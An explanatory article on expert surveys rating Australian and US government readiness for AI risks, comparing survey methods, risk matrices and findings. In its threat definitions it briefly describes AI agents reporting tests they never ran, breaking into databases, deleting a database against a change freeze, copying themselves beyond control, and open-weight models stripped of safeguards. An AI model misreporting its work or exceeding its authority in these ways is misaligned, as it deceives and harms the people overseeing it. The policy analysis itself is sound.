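# Expert assessments of government preparedness for AI risk

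## What it means to rate a government's readiness for AI risk

Preparedness for AI risk, or readiness, is a government's ability to prevent, detect, respond to and recover from harm caused by artificial intelligence. These harms include mistakes by AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision), cyberattacks, biological weapons and systems that escape human control. Some have already happened on a small scale. The worst have never happened, so nobody can judge a government by its record against them. Instead, researchers and advocacy groups in Australia and the United States asked panels of experts about government readiness in 2025 and 2026, and most of the answers were unfavourable.

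The statement "The government is not ready for AI-enabled cyberattacks" is ambiguous. It might mean that attacks are likely, that a single attack would be disastrous, that the law has a gap, or that officials will fall behind as the technology improves. A government could address any one of these problems without changing the others.

### Hazard, likelihood, severity and current measures

A hazard here is an AI system, or a particular use of one, that could cause harm. Likelihood is the chance that the hazard causes harm of a stated size within a stated period. Severity is how bad the harm would be if it occurred. Current measures are the laws, agencies, plans and technical capacity that a government has in place when the experts answer. An adequacy rating is an expert's judgement of whether those measures are enough for the hazard.

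Some surveys measure the adequacy of a government's response separately from the likelihood and severity of the threat. *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission by the Australian charity Good Ancestors to its government's cybersecurity consultation, describes one such survey, which covered five AI threats. For each, experts judged whether current Australian measures were adequate, how likely the threat was to cause "moderate" or greater harm in Australia within five years, and how severe the harm might be. Moderate harm meant more than nine deaths, more than 18 casualties or more than A$20 million in economic cost.

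An invented case shows why the separation matters. Criminals use an AI model to find a flaw in the control software of a town's water utility, then change the chlorine dose. In country A, few criminals target water utilities, and the chance of a serious attempt in the next five years is 2 percent. But the plant has no manual controls, the utility has no duty to report intrusions, and no ministry regards water as its job, so nine in ten attempts would cause harm. In country B, criminals often target utilities, and the chance of a serious attempt over the same period is 60 percent. But the operators can run the pumps by hand, report intrusions within hours and rehearse twice a year, so one in fifty attempts would cause harm.

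Multiply, and the chance of harm comes to 1.8 percent in country A and 1.2 percent in country B. A list of risks ranked by probability would put the two countries nearly side by side, although country A is badly prepared for an unlikely threat and country B is well prepared for a likely one. (Water is a realistic choice. In a survey of American national security practitioners by Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, one respondent put the highest risk with "under-resourced operators of essential services — water, rural power, municipal systems".)

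Ratings of a government's measures and of the likelihood of harm answer separate questions, but they are not fully independent evidence. The 1.8 percent is the chance of harm, not the chance of an attempt, so it already includes a judgement about country A's defences. Good Ancestors also asked about the likelihood of harm, so an expert who thinks poorly of Australia's measures has a reason to rate harm as more likely.

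Rating adequacy also requires a standard. Two experts may agree on every fact, including a 1.8 percent chance of poisoned water over five years, and still give opposite ratings because one finds that risk tolerable compared with the other dangers a town lives with, while the other thinks any avoidable chance of mass poisoning is too high. If the question doesn't specify a standard, each expert will use their own, which will probably be stricter for hazards that could kill a great many people.

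### Prevention, detection, response and recovery

There is no settled way to divide preparedness into parts. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines three hypothetical emergencies facing the US federal government. For each, it describes the threat, asks how officials could detect, prevent or respond to it, and looks for gaps. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, divides preparedness into situational awareness, agile policymaking and incident response. Neither has a separate category for recovery, which deserves one because a government that handles the first day of a crisis well can still handle the following year badly.

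In the water case, prevention means keeping the AI model from helping the attacker and keeping the attacker out of the plant. To do the first, a government needs its own staff, or people it trusts, to test the model for dangerous capabilities without taking the developer's word. CNAS wanted the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to have the funding to act as the federal government's centre of technical expertise, and officials to plan for compulsory testing and information sharing in case voluntary arrangements prove inadequate. But testing achieves little if nobody has the legal power to act on a bad result. The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps*, an article by the team behind the Australian survey, describes such a gap in Australia's critical infrastructure act, which covers AI infrastructure only where it serves government or other critical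 infrastructure. The article argues for extending the act and for rules that bind AI developers, since many of the threats pass through them.

Detection depends on incident reporting. A utility engineer who sees strange commands going to a pump needs somewhere to report them, and the office that receives the report needs to notice when three other towns report the same thing. Employees of AI companies also need somewhere to report concerns. In the loss-of-control scenario by Wasil and colleagues, some of the developer's employees worry about the national security implications of a new system but do not know whom in government to contact. Wasil and colleagues propose regular interviews with staff at the leading companies, a hotline staffed by trained people, and resident inspectors like those at nuclear power plants. CNAS proposes legal protection for whistleblowers.

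Response requires a crisis plan that people have practised. In the water case, the health ministry, the cybersecurity agency, the police and the AI developer would each handle part of the response, and somebody has to be in charge. Wasil and colleagues noted in 2024 that the US National Preparedness Report did not cover AI risk. They recommended formal plans for specific scenarios, "triggers" that settle in advance when a plan takes effect, regular drills, and a clearer division of duties between departments. The government also needs legal powers to order a company to cut off a customer or withdraw a model at short notice.

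Recovery means restoring clean water, compensating the people who fell ill, fixing the flaw and working out what went wrong. CNAS asked for a standing mechanism for review after incidents, so that the lessons reach the people who write the rules. Some losses can't be recovered from, and for these a good crisis plan cannot make up for weak prevention. If someone steals or leaks the weights of a powerful model (the numbers that make up the trained system), copies can circulate beyond any government's reach. Wasil and colleagues warned that this could significantly undermine the government's ability to respond, so they wanted protections in place before developers build sufficiently capable systems.

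An overall adequacy rating combines different aspects of readiness into one answer. One expert might choose "inadequate" because the country has no testing body and another because nobody has ever run a drill, but their answers would look the same in the results.

### Readiness to adopt AI

"AI readiness" more commonly means readiness to use AI. Many indices that rank countries or companies on it measure whether they have the data, computers, skills and management to put the technology to work. A high rank on such an index is not evidence that a government could detect or stop an AI-assisted attack.

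*Ready for What* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2026) belongs to this adoption tradition. In the study, 982 members of the public, recruited through the online survey platform Prolific, rated up to 17 AI and robotics challenges for significance, complexity and readiness, each from 1 to 5. Readiness meant how prepared the community seemed and what resources it had. The participants were not experts and were not rating governments, but one result is relevant to any readiness survey. When participants rated a challenge one point more complex than their own usual level, they rated readiness for it about 0.21 points lower. People who gave higher complexity ratings overall did not generally give lower readiness ratings. A low readiness rating may therefore partly reflect how hard the problem looks, as well as how little anyone has done about it. Whether this is also true of experts on AI risk is unknown,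 though it would be surprising if they showed no such effect.

The two kinds of readiness affect each other. Vaintrob (2025) argues in *The AI Adoption Gap* that the US federal government lags behind private companies in using AI, and that a widening gap would leave it unable to respond to fast-moving, technically complex dangers. But hasty adoption can also put unsafe systems in sensitive places and create opportunities for abuse by whoever controls the software. Vaintrob also expects that a government that moves too slowly now will be more tempted to rush later, during a crisis. A country that installed AI agents in every water utility without testing them could rise in an adoption ranking while becoming less prepared for an attack on those utilities.

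### Four kinds of survey question

Surveys have come at preparedness for AI risk with four kinds of question.

The most direct way to rate readiness is to ask whether current measures are adequate for a given threat. Good Ancestors asked 64 experts this question. A chart in the survey's press release, Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), groups the answers as inadequate, moderately adequate or adequate. Readers could count "moderately adequate" as either a pass or a near miss.

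With the gap question, researchers assume that something is missing and ask respondents what it is. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, asked respondents to choose the most significant gaps in defending against AI threats from a list that included speed of response, legal frameworks and coordination between government and industry. A respondent who thinks the defences are good overall can still name their weakest part, so the answers rank the gaps but don't measure how large they are.

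The Council on Foreign Relations survey *AI and the Next Global Order* asked respondents to forecast how well "domestic institutions in different countries" will have kept pace with AI capabilities by 2035. The five answers ran from "Badly lagging" to "Broadly keeping pace", with a neutral option in the middle. The question doesn't specify a government or a harm, so respondents have to average somehow over courts and regulators everywhere. An institution might also lag behind the technology for years without a disaster, or keep pace and still fail when one occurs.

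The remaining-harm question is how much danger would be left if people took reasonable steps. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used a Delphi study, a survey in several anonymous rounds in which experts see one another's answers and reasons and may revise their own. The panel judged 24 risks under two scenarios. In "Business as Usual", organisations and governments carry on as they are and add no further measures against AI risk. In "Pragmatic Mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address it. The panel does not expect ordinary good policy to remove the harm that persists in the second scenario. Saeri and colleagues kept the descriptions brief on purpose and acknowledge that different experts may therefore have had different sets of policies in mind. The scenarios also combine what companies do with what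 governments do, so the answers are not judgments of governments alone.

| Survey | Who answered | How many | When | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ancestors | Experts in AI, public policy, cybersecurity, national security and law | 64 | Published August 2025 | Adequacy |
| Saeri and colleagues | International AI experts | 272 | Late 2025, three rounds | Remaining harm |
| CFR | Members of CFR and of a network of foreign policy institutes | 362, of whom 237 answered every section | 30 April to 16 June 2026 | Keep pace |
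| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | American national security practitioners and subject experts | 111 | 30 April to 15 July 2026 | Gap |

All four surveys produce percentages, but the percentages measure different things and are not directly comparable. Suppose each survey had reported 40 percent. For the adequacy question, 40 in 100 experts would have chosen one category for one threat in one country. For the gap question, 40 in 100 would have picked an item from a list that allowed several choices, so the figures for all the items can add up to well over 100 percent, and the other 60 experts may still think the item a problem. For the keep-pace question, 40 in 100 would expect a certain state of the world in 2035. In the Delphi survey, each expert spread probability across five levels of severity, so the figure would be the panel's average probability for one level rather than a share of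 experts. That average could come from a panel that agrees on 40 percent, or from one in which some members are almost certain and the rest see little danger.

The two studies also define "catastrophic" differently. Good Ancestors defines a catastrophic event as one that kills more than 1,000 people, causes more than 2,000 casualties or costs more than A$20 billion. Saeri and colleagues require more than a million deaths, more than US$100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy. An AI-assisted attack that killed 5,000 people would be catastrophic in the Australian survey but, on deaths alone, one level below catastrophic in the Delphi study.

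A survey's total headcount can overstate how many people answered a given question. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (Brandt and Segal) reports that 119 of the 362 people in the CFR survey answered only the first two sections, so they did not answer the keep-pace question in the third. The Delphi experts rated the severity only of risks within their own expertise, so the figure for any single risk may come from fewer than 272 people. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues calculate each percentage from the valid answers to that question, which for some specialised topics came from a few dozen people.

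## Adequacy rated threat by threat: the Australian expert survey

On 19 August 2025, Good Ancestors published the *AI Legislation Stress Test*, the survey that comes closest to directly asking experts whether a government is ready. In it, 64 experts rated the Australian government's measures for addressing each of five AI threats. Between 78 and 93 percent chose "inadequate", depending on the threat. Greg Sadler, the lead author, and Luke Freeman, a co-author, presented the survey as the "gap analysis" that the Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, wanted before any new AI rules.

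The experts came from universities, law firms and AI companies, according to the press release by Australians for AI Safety. The charity coordinates this campaign, which had already called for an Australian AI Act and a safety institute. Alexander Saeri, who led the Delphi study of 24 risks, also contributed to the report, so the two projects are not fully independent sources of opinion.

### The five threats

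Two of the threats concern AI agents. In an unreliable agent action, the agent tries to do what its user wanted but does it badly, through error, fabrication or deception. Good Ancestors gives the example of an agent that is supposed to check a system's security and reports tests it never ran. In an unauthorised agent action, the agent works competently towards something the user did not want, or goes beyond its authority, such as by breaking into confidential databases to complete a market research task.

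A real case can fit more than one category. In July 2025 an AI coding agent deleted a company's database during a freeze on changes. Good Ancestors classifies the case under unreliable actions, but it also fits the definition of an unauthorised action because the agent had no permission to delete anything.

In open-weight misuse, users take a model whose developer has published its parameters, remove the safety features, and use it maliciously. The developer can't recall or patch the copies. Good Ancestors cites an experiment in which models complied with fewer than about 5 percent of dangerous requests in their original form, and about 95 percent after researchers removed the safeguards.

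Access to dangerous capabilities means that a model gives people specialist help they could not otherwise get, for instance with a cyberattack or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An open-weight model that helped someone make a pathogen would fall under both threats, so their figures should not be added together.

The charity defined loss of control as an AI system "escaping human control", for example by copying itself or by recursive self-improvement, in which a system uses each gain in capability to improve itself further. The definition doesn't specify how long the escape lasts or whether anyone can reverse it, so experts may have pictured anything from a rogue program that engineers shut down within a week to a permanent takeover.

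### The British risk matrix

The survey's researchers note in The Strategist that Australia has no national risk assessment of its own, so they borrowed a method from the United Kingdom. The British government keeps a classified assessment of the most serious risks facing the country and publishes a version of it. That version, the *National Risk Register* (2025), covers 89 risks, from rail accidents to pandemics, and explains how officials score them.

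The department responsible for a risk starts by writing a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which describes the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. Every score then refers to this scenario because assessors might otherwise compare the best case for one risk with the worst case for another, according to guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024).

Officials next estimate the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for attacks. For an attack, they weigh the attackers' intent and capability and the target's vulnerability, so the estimate already takes defences into account. They then convert the percentage to a score from 1 (below 0.2 percent) to 5 (above 25 percent). British intelligence analysts also attach fixed ranges to verbal labels, such as 40–50 percent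 for "realistic probability" and 55–75 percent for "likely or probable". The Australian results use the same labels.

Officials score the scenario's impact from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, including human welfare, economic damage and essential services, and combine the scores into one. They then plot each risk on a matrix, with likelihood on the horizontal axis and impact on the vertical axis. Both scales are logarithmic, so a risk that scores 3 for likelihood is about five times as likely as one that scores 2.

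The 2026 register adds a scenario for a cyberattack on water infrastructure. *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, in Infosecurity Magazine, describes an attacker who gets into a water company's control systems and deploys destructive malware. The company can no longer see or control its own equipment, and recovery takes several months. Officials put the likelihood of this scenario at 5–25 percent and its impact at "moderate", which means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds.

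Good Ancestors kept the British bands for deaths but renamed most of them, which is a trap for anyone comparing the two countries.

| Deaths | Economic cost in the Australian survey | Australian label | British label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | Under A$20 million | Limited | Minor |
| 9–40 | A$20 million to A$200 million | Moderate | Limited |
| 41–200 | A$200 million to A$2 billion | Significant | Moderate |
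| 201–1,000 | A$2 billion to A$20 billion | Severe | Significant |
| Over 1,000 | Over A$20 billion | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |

The "moderate" attack on a British water company would therefore count as "significant" in Australia. An event also needs to meet only one threshold. A cyberattack that cost A$5 billion and killed nobody would be severe, so a severe rating does not necessarily imply deaths.

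The period that the severity scale covers is less clear. The charity's key lists deaths and costs without a period, which suggests a single event, but the press release refers to deaths "per year", and the article in The Strategist also treats the damage as annual. The difference hardly matters for a one-off disaster, but it can change the rating of a steady stream of small failures. Five years of losses at A$100 million a year, for example, would be moderate on an annual count and significant as a total.

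The Australian survey also differs from the British method in using experts' judgements as its data. For the assessment behind the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023), officials drew on 25,000 pieces of data, and outside experts then challenged the scores. Good Ancestors had no comparable evidence to give its panel, and could hardly have had any for threats this new.

### The ratings

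The table gives the share of experts who chose each answer. "Harm likely" means the expert saw at least a 55 percent chance of moderate or greater harm in Australia within five years. The last two columns show how severe experts expected the threat to be if it occurs, and "significant or worse" includes the catastrophic answers.

| Threat | Measures inadequate | Harm likely | Significant or worse | Catastrophic |
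|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agent actions | 78% | 71% | 48% | Not stated |
| Unauthorised agent actions | 80% | 47% | 43% | 9% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | 84% | 33% | 77% | 42% |
| Open-weight misuse | 86% | 52% | 67% | 17% |
| Loss of control | 93% | 18% | 74% | 54% |

Large majorities of the experts answered "inadequate", whether or not the middle answer, "moderately adequate", is counted as a pass. For open-weight misuse, 5 percent chose "moderately adequate" and 8 percent chose "adequate". For unauthorised agent actions, the shares were 9 and 11 percent.

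The ranking of the threats is less certain than the overall finding. If all 64 experts answered, the gap between 78 and 93 percent is about ten people, and the gap between dangerous capabilities and open-weight misuse is one person.

The high likelihood the experts gave for unreliable agents is also less dramatic than it looks, because A$20 million is a small sum for a national economy. Agents making ordinary mistakes in thousands of businesses could cost that much without any one incident reaching the news. It is unclear whether the experts added up small losses in this way or pictured one large failure.

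The experts rated loss of control the least likely of the five threats to cause harm, yet they rated the government's measures against it the worst. If the same people answered both questions, at least 75 percent of them rated the measures inadequate but did not rate harm as likely.

A threat can be unlikely even if the government's measures against it are inadequate. Few criminals may try to attack a town's water plant, for example, even if it has no manual controls. The panel presumably wasn't counting on measures it considered inadequate to keep the likelihood low, so it must have expected something else to do so until 2030, such as slow technical progress or the developers' own precautions.

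Loss of control may have received the worst adequacy rating because of the harm it could cause. More than half the panel expected catastrophic harm if it happened, against 9 percent for unauthorised agent actions, and people reasonably demand more protection against a threat that could kill thousands. Across the five threats, the "inadequate" share tends to rise with expected severity.

Another possible explanation is that Australia had almost nothing in place for loss of control. An existing regulator can step in when an AI agent makes a mistake in a clinic or an aircraft, but loss of control had no equivalent. In August 2025 Australia had no AI safety institute and depended on foreign institutes and the companies' own laboratories to evaluate advanced models. It had endorsed an international code of conduct that calls on developers to manage the risk of self-replicating models, but it had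 no agency to check whether they did. This can't be the whole explanation, however, because the "inadequate" share was nine points lower for dangerous capabilities, even though Good Ancestors found the law equally lacking there. No rule required developers to test models for dangerous knowledge or stopped them from releasing a model that had it.

The experts may also have been rating the state of the science. No government had a proven way to keep control of a system more capable than its operators, so the experts might have rated any country "inadequate". In the public survey by Wang and colleagues, people gave lower readiness ratings to challenges they found unusually complex, which supports this explanation. Nine points is only about six people, and with just five threats, the more severe of which were mostly also the less likely, the published percentages can't separate these explanations.

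The experts ranked access to dangerous capabilities as the top priority, ahead of loss of control. This seems sensible given their other answers, since they thought such access would do nearly as much damage as loss of control and was considerably more likely to do so. The threat with the worst adequacy rating is therefore not necessarily the one the experts would have the government tackle first.

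### What the likelihood figure refers to

For access to dangerous capabilities, the reported likelihood is 40–50 percent and the reported severity is 201–1,000 deaths or A$2 billion to A$20 billion in damage. The likelihood is the chance of *at least moderate* harm, which starts at around nine deaths or A$20 million. The survey did not ask for the chance of severe harm, so the two figures do not imply a 40–50 percent chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills hundreds of Australians. The article in The Strategist gives them in consecutive sentences, which makes them easy to misread that way.

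Two hypothetical experts illustrate how much this leaves open. Both see a 45% chance that people will use AI's dangerous capabilities to cause at least moderate harm in the next five years.

| Worst harm in the five years | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
| Less than moderate | 55 | 55 |
| Moderate | 27 | 5 |
| Significant | 10 | 8 |
| Severe | 6 | 22 |
| Catastrophic | 2 | 10 |

Both experts would tick "realistic probability" for likelihood and "severe" for "potential severity". But the first is rating how bad a serious attack could plausibly be, while the second is rating the typical harmful case. Although their answers are identical, the first sees a 6 percent chance of severe harm and the second a 22 percent chance. For severe harm or worse, the figures are 8 and 32 percent.

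The only firm limit is that the chance of severe or worse harm can't be higher than the chance of moderate or worse harm. The published wording doesn't show that the experts all answered like the second expert and meant that at least half of the harmful cases would be severe or worse. If they did, an expert who gave 45 percent would be implying at least a 22.5 percent chance of severe or worse harm.

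Combining a panel's answers creates another problem, because the median likelihood and the median severity may come from different people. Suppose one of three panelists gives a likelihood of 70 percent and a severity of "moderate", another gives 45 percent and "catastrophic", and the third gives 10 percent and "severe". The medians are 45 percent and "severe", a pair of answers that none of them gave.

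The British method avoids the mismatch by assigning both scores to the same scenario. Good Ancestors could have done the same by describing a particular attack and asking how likely it was, but it would then have learned nothing about milder or worse attacks.

The same mismatch weakens the authors' claim, benchmarked against the British assessment, that losing control of AI is "comparable to pandemics in likelihood and consequence". The two risks do look comparable on the matrix. The authors give loss of control a likelihood of 10–20 percent, and its median severity is catastrophic. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) puts a future pandemic at 5–25 percent and also rates it catastrophic.

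But sharing a square on the matrix does not make the two risks comparable. The British percentage is the chance of one very bad pandemic in which, according to the Cabinet Office, half the population falls ill and up to 840,000 people die. That would be roughly a third of a million deaths in a population the size of Australia's. The Australian percentage is the chance that loss of control causes about nine or more deaths. The top severity band has no upper limit, so an expert who chose "catastrophic" might have had in mind 2,000 deaths or the end of humanity.

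The authors also write that all five AI risks exceed traditional national security risks such as terrorist attacks on public transport. For loss of control, this is true of severity but not likelihood. The 2025 register gives terrorist attacks on transport the same 5–25 percent band, but over two years. At a constant rate, a 15 percent chance over two years is about a 33 percent chance over five, well above the 10–20 percent for loss of control.

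The British government does not use this method for AI itself. It classes AI as a "chronic" risk, one that erodes security or the economy over years, and leaves it off the matrix. According to the 2025 register, estimates of probability and impact work less well for systemic, enduring risks. Officials assess these risks through a separate process and consider how AI might worsen particular emergencies, such as cyberattacks.

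This counts against the Australian survey more for some threats than for others. An AI-assisted chemical attack would happen on a particular day, so it fits the matrix as well as any other attack. Loss of control might also be a distinct event, though it could equally develop gradually over months. Unreliable agents fit badly because they make mistakes all the time, so there is no single event whose likelihood the experts could estimate.

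### Risks the panel did not rate

The authors chose these five threats because they cut across the responsibilities of existing regulators and no regulator seemed to be in charge of them. At the start of their article, they grant that existing regulators "have most AI risks under control", and they name the Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates medical devices, and the Civil Aviation Safety Authority as the right bodies for AI in their own fields. The 78 to 93 percent of experts who judged regulation inadequate were rating it against these five threats, so the survey can't show that they consider Australian AI regulation inadequate overall.

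Their case for the narrow focus is reasonable. The same general-purpose model might underlie a medical device, a bank's customer service and a hacker's toolkit. The medicines regulator can reject an unsafe device, but neither it nor anyone else has authority over the model's ability to write malware. Sadler argues in the press release that the rules should bind whoever is best placed to manage a risk, and some risks come from inside a model that only its developer can change. Sadler compares putting that burden on the businesses that use AI to telling motorists to fit their own airbags. They add that rare events with catastrophic consequences should be handled by the national security community, whose job is to think about them, while a sector regulator mostly deals with the products it oversees.

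The result still has some value despite the selection, because the experts were free to disagree with the authors. They could have said that criminal law already deals with people who use AI to build weapons, or that Australia can do little about a laboratory in California and has done what it can. In *Keep Australians safe*, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources says the country's existing, largely technology-neutral laws are strong, but few of the experts agreed when it came to these threats.

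The survey has no point of comparison. The authors judge that most AI risks are under control, but none of the five threats tests that judgement, and even the lowest "inadequate" share is 78 percent. The answers would be much easier to interpret if the survey had included a risk the authors considered well covered, such as faulty AI in a medical scanner. If 20 percent of the panel had called those measures inadequate, we would know that the experts distinguish between good and bad coverage, and the 93 percent for loss of control would be more convincing. If 75 percent had, the high figures might mostly reflect the panel's pessimism about AI regulation in general.

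In its press release, Australians for AI Safety also said that the experts found "current laws inadequate", but the question was about government measures as a whole. An expert who thought the laws were fine but wanted more funding for regulators to hire people who understand AI could also have chosen "inadequate".

The ratings also predate Australia's AI safety institute, which the government announced in late November 2025. The National AI Plan followed on 2 December, according to the University of Sydney's *Australia's national AI plan released* (2025), and Shepparton News has since reported that the institute has begun testing AI tools. Good Ancestors polled 139 AI safety and policy professionals late in 2025, according to Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026), but that poll covered the new institute's prospects and did not repeat the adequacy question.

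## Gaps named by American national security practitioners

Most respondents to the American survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues had worked in the government they were assessing, whereas the experts who rated Australia's measures came from universities, law firms and AI companies. Of the 111 respondents, 87 percent had served or were serving in the US government, for a median of ten years. Of those, 47 percent had worked in the Department of Defense, 36 percent in the State Department and 33 percent in the Executive Office of the President. Some had been under secretaries, generals or senior directors on the National Security Council staff.

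Insiders know things outsiders have to guess at, such as whether anyone in the office that receives a warning can understand it. They may also have reasons to slant their answers, since a serving official might want a bigger budget and a former one might dislike what a successor has done. The researchers kept every answer confidential, so serving officials could at least criticise their own departments more freely.

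The Institute for Security and Technology launched the project in October 2025 with support from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has published a call to prohibit superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. *AI Risk Barometer*, the project page from before the results, opens with the premise that AI is "advancing faster than our ability to govern it", so the organisers had a view on readiness before they asked for anyone else's. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert forecasts, advised on the questions, and two of its staff are among the report's four authors.

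The questionnaire had more than 70 questions. Of the 350 people invited, 111 completed it, for a $150 honorarium. Everyone answered the general sections on risk, warfare and policy. The sections on cybersecurity, nuclear weapons, and chemical and biological weapons were optional.

The survey's timing matters for interpreting its answers. In *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Mauro (2026) quotes Tkeshelashvili as saying that the survey opened on 30 April, right after Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos model and Project Glasswing, its effort to find software flaws with AI. It closed on 15 July, just before the news that an autonomous OpenAI agent had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

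### A list of gaps instead of a grade

Fifty-nine percent of respondents chose speed of response as among the most significant gaps in defending against AI threats, 48 percent chose legal and regulatory frameworks, and 38 percent chose coordination between government and industry.

These figures rank the gaps without grading the defences as a whole, so although they look milder than the Australian ones, they don't mean that American experts think better of their government.

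A gap question is also a poor way to track progress. If every department halved its response time next year, speed could still be the weakest part of the defences, and the 59 percent might not change. The figures depend on the list of options, too. Splitting "legal and regulatory frameworks" into powers over AI companies and rules for the government's own use would probably have given each part a smaller share than 48 percent. Everyone saw the options in the same order, which the researchers acknowledge may have favoured those near the top.

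A graded scale avoids some of these problems. In 2026 Booz Allen, a contractor that sells cyber defence services to the US government, surveyed federal cyber and IT leaders about their readiness for AI-enabled cyber defence. Six percent said they were fully prepared, 25 percent substantially and 48 percent partially. Another 20 percent were at an early stage, and 2 percent had not made it a priority. If the company repeats the survey, it can see whether people have moved up the scale. But "fully prepared" meant having AI-based security systems "actively deployed", so the scale measures readiness to adopt AI rather than readiness for an attack.

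Speed of response, the most common answer to the gap question, could refer to very different delays. In the water utility case, malware might spread through the control network in minutes, officials might need days to get the AI model withdrawn, and the utility might wait years for better software. Respondents who took the cyber section were probably thinking of the first problem, since 70 percent of them ranked attacks that outpace defenders among their top three challenges. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues mostly discuss the wait for better software, and compare the result to the Pentagon's "valley of death", the gap between a promising prototype and equipment that troops can use. Automated defences would help against fast-moving malware, but they wouldn't give officials the legal power to withdraw a model.

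Some respondents may have wanted the government to adopt AI faster. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An official who agreed with that sentence and one who wanted quicker emergency shutdowns could both have chosen speed of response, although the policies they wanted might conflict.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the leading gaps as institutional rather than technical. This is clearly true of the gaps in law and coordination, but only partly true of the gap in speed. A small utility with slow detection software has a technical problem, even if the cause is that nobody funded better software.

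### Expertise, testing and warning signs

The researchers also asked respondents to describe, in their own words, the most significant gap in the national security community's *understanding* of AI. Like the list, this question presupposes a gap. It also steers respondents towards what officials know, so it is unsurprising that many mentioned missing expertise. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), nevertheless presents these answers as blunt judgements of policymakers' readiness.

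The answers are more useful for explaining how a lack of expertise could leave a government exposed. Respondents complained of a "lack of technical expertise among senior officials" and of too few people below them with the right skills. A department without that expertise can't check what an AI system does, so it relies on the company selling the system. The same companies then advise on the rules that will bind them. One respondent warned that this lets them shape policy for profit in ways that harm the public, and Cybersecurity Dive made that warning one of the main points of its coverage.

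CNAS (2025) described the problem similarly before the survey began. It found that technical expertise was concentrated in a handful of companies, and it expected voluntary information sharing to become less reliable as those companies had more to lose from openness. Some respondents wanted the government to fund its own research into AI systems' weaknesses. They preferred sharing information with industry to a "Manhattan Project" for AI, which they thought would increase dependence on a few firms.

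Respondents also often raised independent testing. They described years of underinvestment, no independent evaluation process and no reliable way to measure what the most advanced models can do. Taken literally, the last two claims are too strong, because the United States has a Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also note that the defence act for 2026 provided for a standard framework for assessing models at the Pentagon. But the Pentagon needs people to apply that framework, and if it lacks staff who can design a hard test, it may end up running the tests that the vendor suggests.

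The third complaint was that the government has no process for acting on signs that an AI system is getting out of control. An engineer might see a model copying itself to an outside server and report it, but no rule establishes who decides what happens next or how serious the evidence must be before they act. Wasil and colleagues proposed their "triggers" to address this problem.

There is little evidence that respondents widely shared this last concern. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues attribute it to respondents within a "smaller but insistent group" in their detailed findings, but they write in their discussion of the key findings that "respondents were clear" that no such mechanism exists. One of their supporting quotations, about "little to no legal frameworks or guidelines for use", concerns the use of AI in general. Even a good process would need warning signs to act on. When the researchers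 asked whether reliable warning signs would come before AI with human-level ability in every field, 39 percent of respondents were confident, 5 percent very confident and 39 percent sceptical.

The report rarely gives numbers for the written answers. These questions were optional, and the researchers used language models to help find common themes, then read the answers themselves to check. In their summary, they claim "near-universal agreement" that the national security sector underestimates the pace of AI progress. But some respondents they quote said that leaders both overestimate and underestimate AI. One thought that leaders overestimate current systems and underestimate the difficulty of fitting them into military equipment. Although the written answers are good evidence of what worries experienced officials, they are weak evidence of how common each worry is.

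### Regaining control of an AI system in cyberspace

Forty-two people answered the optional cyber section. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe them as mostly cybersecurity experts, but only 16 percent of all respondents, or about 18 people, listed cybersecurity as an area of expertise, so many of the 42 must have known the subject from related fields.

One question was how confident respondents were that operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its intended scope in cyberspace. None were highly confident, 28 percent were somewhat confident, 26 percent were not confident or thought it might be impossible, and 48 percent said that it "depends entirely on implementation". The shares add up to 102 percent, presumably because of rounding, and the 28 and 26 percent groups differ by at most one person.

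"Depends entirely on implementation" is a reasonable answer to a very general question. If an agent runs on a single company server with narrow permissions, an operator can cut its access and restore the damaged files. But the operator may not know where the agent is if it has stolen passwords and copied itself to machines in several countries. Some of the 48 percent who gave this answer may have thought that control is easy to regain in a well-designed system, and others that almost nobody builds systems that way, so they were not necessarily halfway between confidence and pessimism.

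The question also concerned operators, who might be a company's engineers, rather than the government. A government could still do a lot to affect the outcome by requiring narrow permissions, activity logs and a tested way to shut an agent down. The respondents seemed to want something similar, since 85 percent favoured oversight before AI agents reach a set of advanced hacking capabilities. But 92 percent thought agents could already find software vulnerabilities on their own, and 82 percent thought they could match human experts on particular tasks, which would mean much of that oversight was already late.

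Respondents disagreed about what form regulation should take. A mix of federal baselines and rules for each sector was favoured by 36 percent, while 31 percent preferred sector-specific standards and 26 percent preferred mandatory federal requirements across all sectors. In total, 93 percent wanted some kind of standard. In its press release, the Institute for Security and Technology reported this as 93 percent in favour of "mandatory regulations", although only the least popular of the three options was described as mandatory.

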